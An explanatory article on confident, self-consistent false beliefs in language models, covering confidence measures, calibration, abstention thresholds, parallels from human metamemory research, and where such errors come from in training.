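# Finding and correcting confident false beliefs in language models

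## What a confident false belief is, and why abstention misses it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text (pretraining), then to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people want (post-training). What it can then state without documents or tools comes from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. Researchers call this its parametric knowledge. Some of what it states is false. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe such "hallucinations" as confident, plausible falsehoods and note that they persist in the best models. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, one answered "Polynomial Gaussian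 Gradient Bandwidth", one named a closed-end investment fund, and one answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (there is a Production Guild of Great Britain), and none answered "I don't know".

A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence by some stated measure. The error is also self-consistent if the model gives an answer with the same wrong meaning every time it is sampled on that question. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) distinguishes cases where the model is "wrong but certain" from ignorance, where the model lacks the answer and its output probabilities reflect this. Developers can address ignorance reasonably well by training or instructing the model to abstain when its confidence is low. Abstention does not help when a medical assistant states the wrong drug interaction with full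 assurance, which is one of Gorbett and Jana's examples.

"Hallucination" is a poor name for these errors because researchers use it for nearly everything a model gets wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

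### In what sense a model believes something

As a working definition, a model believes a claim to the extent that it asserts the claim, repeats it across phrasings and samples, and reasons from it. Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One such answer may be an accident, since models usually pick each token with some randomness. It starts to look like a belief if the model also answers Sydney when asked for the seat of the federal government, gives the same answer in twenty fresh samples, and, when asked how far the Opera House is from the capital, answers that it is in the same city.

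Whether such talk earns its keep is partly an empirical matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For every case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and most for a decision or a bet. They then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses, and that the chance of each yes-or-no choice rose with it:

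logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β above zero

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. If the model's answers did not hang together, no single number could reproduce them. For the most capable models it could. Inferring z from some of the responses let Smolin and Wilder rank the others correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models did much worse.

Those tasks are forecasts and diagnoses, so the result carries over to plain facts only by analogy. When Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason first and then asked for a probability several times, about half of the variation within a case came from which reasoning the model had already written. Some of what looks like belief therefore comes from one conversation rather than from the weights, which is a good reason to use fresh samples.

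Some philosophers object to the word "belief" altogether. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a simple question-answering model does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it does not inhabit the world its human users share. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan allows that less caution is needed as systems gain abilities such as retrieving web pages or running code. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but doubt that current tests track them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that an internal representation must meet to count as a belief, and concede that perhaps none does. Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results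 and still reject the word. The dispute matters little here, because a false claim about a drug interaction that survives rephrasing, resampling and follow-up questions needs to be found and corrected whether or not we call it a belief.

### Four measures of confidence

Token probability comes straight from the model's output. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, take the geometric mean over the n tokens of the answer:

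confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Averaging can raise a name's score substantially, because nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, which largely determines the rest. If the first token of a three-token name has probability 0.6 and the other two are nearly certain, the name scores about 0.84.

Agreement can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. It is the share of sampled answers to the same question that fall in the largest matching group, so 40 matching answers out of 50 give 0.8. Semantic entropy, a refinement, measures the spread of meanings among the samples. On multiple-choice questions with four options, agreement can hardly fall below 0.25 even if the model guesses. It can also be high when the majority answer is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers by GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of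 graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of 50 samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

P(True) is a model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true. To measure it, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model the question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability tended to be near 50% whatever the answer, but adding examples made it reasonably informative.

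The last and simplest measure is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this stated confidence alongside P(True) and agreement. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of 27 confidence methods, groups stated confidence with P(True) because in both the model assesses its own answer. For the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. The stated probability is therefore a good report of what the model will do next, but it doesn't establish that the belief is true, because a confident error is a faithful report of a false belief.

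The measures pick out different answers as confident. On 50 GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1 mini, Ding found that correctness had a rank correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to tell which measure was best. Kim and colleagues use none of the four and count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. A count of confident errors therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure and cut-off produced it.

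### What calibration promises

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should contain 80 correct ones. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin m by its number of answers nₘ:

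ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Calibration is defined over groups of answers, so even a model with a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero must get some confident answers wrong. Of the answers it gives at 95% confidence, one in twenty is wrong. Yang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model attaches the same confidence q to every answer and has accuracy a, so its ECE is |a − q|. A model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence on every answer therefore has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

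That second ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kadavath and colleagues point out that AUROC does not measure calibration. For example, halving every confidence score would make a well-calibrated model badly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

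Recalibrating a model does not correct it either. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw output scores by one fitted number before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence but does not change its top answer. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for confident errors in classifiers already calibrated this way, so that any errors found would not simply result from poor calibration.

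### The threshold, and an audit of 1,000 answers

Abstention turns a confidence measure into a rule: answer if confidence exceeds a threshold t, otherwise decline. The best t depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). The best threshold is therefore t = L/(1 + L), or equivalently L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Most popular benchmarks don't penalize errors, so the best threshold is zero and any guess that might be right scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues see this as one reason models keep guessing. A model given no threshold may still behave as if it had one. *Causal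 Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates this threshold at about 39% confidence for Gemma 27B, an open model from Google.

Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 factual questions, marks the answers, and splits them by whether the model's confidence clears the threshold. The counts are invented.

| | Confident | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 60 | 760 |
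| Wrong | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

If the model declines whenever it is unsure, it avoids 180 of its 240 errors but also withholds 60 right answers. It still gives 760 answers, of which 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 24% to 7.9%. The model states all 60 of these errors with confidence. A careful reader who already ignored the unsure answers gains nothing from the change, because that reader still believes the same 60 errors.

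The same model could be perfectly calibrated. Suppose it assigns 92% confidence to each confident answer and 25% to each unsure one. Of the 760 confident answers, 700 (92%) are right, and of the 240 unsure ones, 60 (25%) are right. ECE is then zero, up to rounding, despite the 60 confident errors. AUROC over the whole set is 0.84, but it is above 0.5 only because of the 180 unsure errors, which abstention would catch anyway. Among the 760 confident answers, which all have the same confidence, AUROC is 0.5. Raising the threshold above 92% would remove the 60 errors, but the model would then abstain on every question.

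Real confidence scores are more spread out than that, so a stricter threshold ought to buy something. It buys rather little. Huang and colleagues split the answers of several small open models to 22,267 trivia questions in the same way, with the cut at a token probability of 0.95. For the post-trained version of Mistral-7B the four cells were:

| | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4,133 | 5,125 |
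| Wrong | 1,366 | 11,605 |

Declining to answer below the 0.95 confidence cut would remove about nine errors in ten. It would also discard more right answers than it kept, and about a quarter of the remaining answers would still be wrong. Huang and colleagues then ranked the confident answers by confidence and dropped the lowest fifth, which raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. Gorbett and Jana call a model's own uncertainty signals "blind to this case by construction". That is a little too strong on these figures, since differences in confidence above 0.95 still help identify wrong answers, though not by much.

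Any such count includes some marking errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the usual cause, a valid answer missing from the list of accepted ones. Huang and colleagues had their labels audited double-blind and report a fidelity above 98.6%, so marking errors can explain only a small fraction of the 1,366.

Mistral-7B is small, but much stronger models have the same problem. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the 4,326 questions of a factual test called SimpleQA and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models declined more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Even so, at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. This means that over a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong when the rule asked for 75% confidence, and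 over a tenth when it asked for 90%. Kim and colleagues expect confident errors to make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes as models decline more often when unsure.

Dealing with the 60 confident errors takes five steps. The first is to measure them, because without a marked set of questions and a stated cut-off nobody knows whether there are 60 or 600. The second is to sort them. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model holds the right answer somewhere in its weights, while Kim and colleagues sort them by whether some rewording brings it out (a recoverable error) or none does (a persistent one). The third step is to find such errors in ordinary use, where there is no answer key and the 60 wrong answers look just like the 700 right ones. The available clues are the model's own signals, its internal states, the answers of other models, and outside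 evidence. The fourth step is to correct the errors, either within a conversation or in the weights. The last is to check that the new answers hold when the questions are reworded, and that none of the 700 right answers has become wrong.

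## How people judge what they know, and when that judgement fails

Psychologists were studying confident errors decades before language models existed. This work belongs to the study of metamemory, which is a person's monitoring and control of their own memory, including the sense of knowing or not knowing something. According to one theory, people are confident in an answer when their thoughts about the question consistently favour it, so confidence is a guide to truth only where the consistently favoured answers are true. The theory applies almost unchanged to agreement among a model's samples.

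### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide mental work into two levels. Reading, memorizing and recalling happen at the object level, and the meta-level holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which starts, changes or stops the work. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who judges whether they have learned a chapter (monitoring) and decides whether to read it again (control).

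People's threshold for giving an answer can change while their memory stays the same. Nelson and Narens report that marijuana makes people give more wrong answers on recall tests without affecting how many they get right. High altitude, tested on Mount Everest, reduced the number of wrong answers, again without affecting the number of right ones. These shifts resemble a developer moving a model's abstention threshold.

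How well people control their studying also depends on how accurately they monitor what they know. In one experiment, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled only 49%. In some early experiments, people saw number-word pairs once and judged which ones they would later recognize. Their judgements were very consistent but almost useless for predicting recognition. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, which shows a stable but distorted image.

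### The sense of knowing is an inference

Hart proposed in 1965 that people have an internal monitor that checks whether an answer is in memory. Most researchers now think that people infer whether they know the answer from cues, such as how familiar the question seems, how quickly an answer comes (its fluency) and how many fragments come to mind.

Two of Nelson and Narens's experiments are hard to explain if people judge what they know by reading their memories directly. In one, people learned some word pairs until they had recalled them once and others until they had recalled them five times. Weeks later, for pairs they could no longer recall, their feeling of knowing depended more on how often they believed they had recalled the pair than on how often they really had. In the other, after people failed to recall an answer, it flashed very briefly on a screen. Recall rose to 28%, compared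 with 10% after a flash of nonsense, but the feeling of knowing hardly changed.

Fluency can also raise confidence by itself. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008) describes an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which people saw possible answers before the quiz. Those answers then came to mind faster, and people trusted them more. In another experiment, people who listed four reasons for their answer were less confident than people who listed one. Presumably the fourth reason was hard to find, and that difficulty lowered their confidence more than the extra reasons raised it.

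People do have some private information about their own memories. To measure it, Nelson and Narens use a correlation called gamma. Take all pairs of items in which the person got one right and one wrong. If C is the number of pairs in which the right item had the higher rating, and D the number in which the wrong one did, then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. If no ratings are tied, it equals 2 × AUROC − 1. People's own feelings of knowing predicted which forgotten answers they would recognize, with a gamma of +0.28. The average of other people's feelings of knowing predicted this less well, at +0.12, but the share of other people who could recall each answer predicted it best, at +0.38.

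### Confidence follows the majority

In a 1975 study, Koriat asked people to match word pairs from languages they did not know, such as *tuun* and *luk*, with English opposites such as "deep" and "shallow". They did somewhat better than chance, at 58%. They also seemed to know when they were right, because accuracy rose from 54% for what they called wild guesses to 66% for their most confident matches. They could not have been remembering the words. Koriat suspected that people felt confident in a match for the same reasons that most people chose it, and that the popular match was usually right. In a second study, Koriat added many pairs on which most people would choose wrongly. On those pairs, people were more confident when they were wrong.

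Koriat's 2008 experiment extended this to general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students at the University of Haifa answered 105 questions with two options each and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. After a short break, they answered and rated all the questions again. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions. A significant majority (at least 28 of the 41) chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13. Neither answer had such a majority on the other 57.

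The gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was +0.47 on the 35 questions that most people got right, −0.24 on the 13 that most got wrong, and +0.04, indistinguishable from zero, on the other 57. On the 13 that most got wrong, people were right 23% of the time but had a mean confidence of 69%. The correlation reversed on these questions for the better-informed half of the students as well as for the rest. Koriat calls this pattern the consensuality principle, meaning that people are more confident when they choose the most common answer, whether or not it is right.

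People also answered faster when they chose the majority's answer, and they were more likely to repeat that answer in the second round. This was true whether the majority was right or wrong.

The effect has held up beyond that small set of thirteen questions. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) collected 16 experiments on subjects as different as geography, line lengths, other people's preferences and memory for sentences, and found the reversal in all of them. In a further study, 120 students answered 62 questions that most people get right and 62 that most people get wrong, with majorities of similar size in both sets.

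| | Answers right | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions most people get right | 68.6% | 70.0% | 0.600 |
| Questions most people get wrong | 31.0% | 69.8% | 0.432 |
| All 124 questions | 49.8% | 69.9% | 0.516 |

Mean confidence was almost the same on both sets, so the students could not tell from their confidence that a question was misleading. They look well calibrated on the first set and badly overconfident on the second. When Koriat scored the same confidence ratings by how well they predicted whether an answer was the majority one, rather than whether it was correct, AUROC over all the questions rose from 0.516 to 0.591.

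One could object that Koriat deliberately chose misleading questions. Psychologists of the "ecological" school, such as Gigerenzer, argue that overconfidence largely disappears when researchers sample questions fairly from a natural category. Koriat agrees that misleading questions are rare and thinks this is why confidence usually predicts accuracy. When Koriat sampled questions comparing European countries in this way, people were right about 79% of the time and AUROC was 0.674. Confidence is therefore useful in everyday life, but a good score on ordinary questions doesn't show that people can recognize their errors on misleading ones.

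People's confidence in an answer seems to depend on whether it is true, as well as on how many people choose it. In the 2008 data, on questions with majorities of matching size, people were 15.8 points more confident in the majority answer than in the minority answer when the majority was right, but only 4.8 points more confident when it was wrong. Koriat also mentions a participant who was completely confident that Canberra, not Sydney, is the capital of Australia, having once lived there. Most people get that question wrong. Koriat leaves open the possibility that some answers rest on direct knowledge.

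### The self-consistency model

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, explains the pattern with a simple sampling model. Each two-option question has a pool of considerations that most people share, such as facts, associations, images and hunches. A person draws a small sample from the pool, perhaps seven, and each one counts as a vote for one of the options. The person picks the option with more votes and bases confidence on how lopsided the vote was. If p̂ is the share of the sample that favours one option and q̂ = 1 − p̂, then

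self-consistency = 1 − √(p̂q̂)

A vote of four to three gives 0.51, six to one gives 0.65, and a unanimous vote gives 1.

Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour Sydney, because it is the largest and most famous city in Australia. If each person draws seven, 87% of people will choose Sydney. The chance of drawing at least six considerations for Sydney is 33%, while the chance of drawing at least six for Canberra is 0.4%. People who choose Sydney therefore tend to have more lopsided samples than people who choose Canberra. On average the formula gives 0.61 for those who choose Sydney and 0.52 for those who choose Canberra. The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, so if the same 70% favoured the right answer, the majority would be right and the numbers would be identical.

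If the model is correct, a person's confidence is a forecast of whether they would choose the same answer again. The 2008 data fit this well, with students repeating 95% of the answers in which their confidence was above their own median and 74% of those below it. Koriat (2024) makes the general claim that confidence reflects reliability directly and accuracy only indirectly. Smolin and Wilder similarly found that language models' stated probabilities predicted the models' other responses well.

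The same thing happens within one person. Koriat (2011) had people compare the lengths of irregular lines and the areas of shapes five times. Confidence tracked accuracy only when a person's consistent choices were correct. When people usually chose wrongly on an item, they were more confident in their wrong choices than in their right ones. This is the nearest human equivalent of a model's self-consistent error, although here the person sometimes gave the right answer too.

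### Separating a misconception from a gap

A student who has never learned a topic needs to be taught it, while one with a firm false idea usually needs a different kind of lesson, known as conceptual change. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed a simple way for teachers to tell these students apart, the Certainty of Response Index. The student answers a multiple-choice question and then rates their certainty from 0, a total guess, to 5, completely certain. A wrong answer counts as a gap in knowledge if certainty is low (0 to 2) and as a misconception if it is high (3 to 5).

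Take a question from mechanics, the subject for which they devised the index. A ball thrown straight up has left the hand and is still rising. Ignoring air resistance, which forces act on it? The right answer is gravity alone. A common wrong answer adds an upward force left over from the throw. Four invented students might answer like this:

| Student | Answer | Certainty | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
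| Ana | Gravity alone | 5 | Knows it |
| Ben | Gravity alone | 1 | Gap, with a lucky guess |
| Chloe | Gravity and an upward force | 1 | Gap |
| Dev | Gravity and an upward force | 5 | Misconception |

These four cases correspond to the four cells of the audit in the previous section, with Dev's in the same cell as the 60 confident errors. Marking only for correctness would group Ben with Ana and Chloe with Dev.

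Other tests split each item into several questions, or tiers. A two-tier test asks for the answer and the reason behind it. Later three-tier tests add one certainty rating, and four-tier tests ask for separate certainty ratings for the answer and the reason. The reason can change the classification. If Ana explains that the ball used up its push before leaving the hand, she has the right answer and a misconception about force, which the original index would not detect. *New Diagnostic Test Measures Misconceptions*, a summary from the North American Association for Environmental Education (NAAEE), describes a three-tier test of 256 trainee teachers on atmospheric problems. Their knowledge scores were low but their certainty was moderate. The test identified five common misconceptions, including the idea that damage to the ozone layer causes global warming.

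High certainty on one occasion is weaker evidence of a fixed belief than it seems. Survey respondents who say they are 100% certain of a falsehood, such as that electrons are larger than atoms, quite often change their answer when researchers ask again later. Dev may have a settled theory of force, or may have just worked out a plausible answer and felt sure of it. Asking Dev again in different words would help distinguish the two.

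### The Moses illusion

People can make errors even when they know the relevant facts and hold no misconception about them. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Across four distorted questions, people still gave the expected answer 52.3% of the time, despite having the knowledge to see the mistake.

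Erickson and Mattson then moved the name to the front, in the form "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether the statement was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. They changed both the word order and the task, so it is not clear which helped more, but neither change gave people any information about Noah. On the cue-based account, Moses is a familiar biblical figure who fits the story well enough that "two" comes easily and nothing prompts a check. People can evidently know the right answer and still make the mistake if the question doesn't bring that answer to mind. Psychologists call such slips semantic illusions, the term Kim and colleagues use for recoverable errors in models.

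### What this predicts for a model that checks its own consistency

The agreement measure is Koriat's model with sampled answers in place of considerations. If a language model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.7 in every fresh sample and the right answer with probability 0.3, the wrong answer wins a vote of 7 samples 87% of the time and a vote of 51 samples more than 99% of the time. Extra samples measure the model's consistency more precisely, but they also make the wrong answer look more secure. If each answer's confidence is its share of the samples, the right answers to such questions always get lower confidence than the wrong ones, and AUROC falls below 0.5. When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is zero. As Koriat's account would lead one to expect, Ding found that GPT-4.1's samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

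A detector's score therefore also depends heavily on the questions used to test it. The same students, using the same confidence scale, had an AUROC of 0.600 on one half of the test and 0.432 on the other. A consistency check that does well on a benchmark where the model is mostly right may fail on questions where the model's usual answer is wrong.

The analogy has limits. Repeated answers are better evidence about a model than about a person, because a person taking a quiz twice may remember the first answer and repeat it, whereas a model in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier samples. However, the variation in a model's answers depends partly on its "temperature", a setting developers can adjust to control the randomness in choosing each token. At a temperature of zero, a model will repeat nearly everything, including its guesses. People have no such setting, but they can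 notice themselves hesitating and sometimes, like the participant from Canberra, remember where they learned something.

The counterpart of majority opinion among people is agreement among different models, rather than among one model's samples, which are more like one person's repeated answers. The people in Koriat's crowds agreed on wrong answers because they drew on the same misleading considerations, and models that have learned from much the same text could do so too.

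The biggest difference between people and language models is what an outsider can measure. Koriat's results are evidence against the idea that people can simply inspect their memories, but they don't show that a memory of something true and a memory of something false are identical in the brain. Psychologists have had to work mostly from answers, ratings and response times. With an open model, researchers can record the internal activity behind each answer and look for signs of error that the model's confidence does not reflect.

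## Where confident errors come from and how common they are

The students Koriat tested were confidently wrong when most of what came to mind favoured the wrong answer. Training determines which answer a language model favours, and that answer can be wrong for several reasons. The training text may repeat a falsehood or hardly mention the fact. A familiar name may keep the model from saying "I don't know". Post-training may reward the model for answering rather than declining, and may push its confidence above its accuracy.

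### Falsehoods that the training text repeats

In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception or superstition. When they asked GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it answered that coughing can help. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. They attributed this to larger models imitating their training text more closely, including its mistakes.

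That scaling result has been a poor predictor of how later models behave. It came mostly from models with little or no post-training. InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. Developers know the popular misconceptions and can train against them. The questions have also been public for years, so a high score today may partly reflect training on the answers.

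The mechanism still applies to falsehoods that nobody has listed, such as a wrong date that one reference work printed and a hundred websites copied. A model pretrained on those pages learns to give the wrong date with high probability in every sample, and a different model trained on the same pages may well give it too. Larger models are not obviously less prone to such errors, and in some model families self-consistent errors become more common as size increases.

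### Facts that the training text rarely states

Even if every sentence in the training text were true, pretraining would still produce a model that writes false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by connecting writing to judging. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are which. Any pretrained model can be turned into a classifier for this test. It accepts a statement if the model would write it with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Then

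generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration: the gap between the share of the training text that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

The proof covers the classifier's two possible mistakes. If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, while the error's weight in the test is only 1/(2|E|), which gives the factor of 2. If it rejects valid statements, some share of the training text lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model puts about the same share of its output there. Valid statements below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that output must be errors.

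A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones (the right date and "I don't know"), so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier mislabels 10% of birthday statements, the model's error rate on birthdays must be at least 19% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its score on the pretraining objective.

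For facts with no pattern, a second theorem sets a lower bound on the error rate based on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because, as Alan Turing showed, the share of one-offs in a sample estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new, and no one can work out a birthday that never appeared. The theorem does not imply that the model forgets facts it has seen once. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million, so it is informative only for large training sets.

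A model can also be badly suited to a task that does have a pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

These errors are not necessarily confident. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three are wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. A calibrated model with no information would give similarly varied answers, because it would spread its probability over the calendar. Anyone who asks twice can see from the different dates that the model is uncertain, even though it answers each time.

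### Graders that give nothing for "I don't know"

Post-training should teach a model to decline in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks discourage this. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a flawed answer. Guessing therefore scores better than declining, so developers who tune their models to these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

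They propose writing a confidence target t into the instructions of mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and a right one earns 1, so a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t, as with the abstention threshold. An auditor can check whether a model follows this policy by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different targets, without asking it for a probability.

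The rule can only work through the model's confidence. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is a loss of 3 points, so it should decline. If it is 97% sure of a false answer, its confidence implies an expected gain of 0.7 points, so it answers and loses 9. Penalties during training could make the model less sure of such false answers, but only if something distinguishes them from right answers. Kalai and colleagues therefore explain unsure guesses better than confident errors. In the audit of 1,000 answers, their argument applies mainly to the 180 unsure errors, not the 60 confident ones.

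### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

A model may fail to detect that it lacks an answer because it recognizes the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2, an open Google model, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-name features responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men".

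When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the chat version of the smaller Gemma refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also refused to say where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example the model then invented a date of birth for a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have put an existing recognition signal to a new use.

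Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model declines to answer, but features for well-known names, such as Michael Jordan, switch that default off. If the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing, the default may switch off anyway, and the model makes up a plausible answer. For example, when researchers asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous image-recognition paper that Karpathy did not write. Suppressing the known-name features strongly enough made the model decline. People's feeling of knowing also rises when a question seems familiar, whether or not they have the answer.

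The evidence for this account is limited. Ferrando and colleagues had to add a signal about twice as large as the model's normal activity, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. The account explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it would give the same wrong answer every time.

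Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found something close to the opposite in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that appears to answer by default. It declined 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended and nearly all naming a year. It never declined a question about an obscure earlier fact, though it got two thirds of those questions wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars. Its five most confident wrong answers all had token probabilities of about 0.95. When Kazei pushed the model's internal state away from refusal, most refusals turned into wrong answers, while right answers stayed right. The direction of that push seems to control how the model begins its reply, not what it knows. The familiarity circuit may therefore result from how some developers train their models to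 decline, rather than being a general feature of language models.

### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In two charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. The match was noticeably worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score.

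Language models likely learn overconfidence partly from the ratings used to train them. These ratings often come from a separate reward model, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models tend to favour high-confidence answers whether or not they are correct. The chat format also affects their confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

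Automatic checking of final answers avoids the reward model's bias but doesn't prevent overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured expected calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics benchmarks, mostly from overconfidence. It also found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers raised confidence further and made the overconfidence worse.

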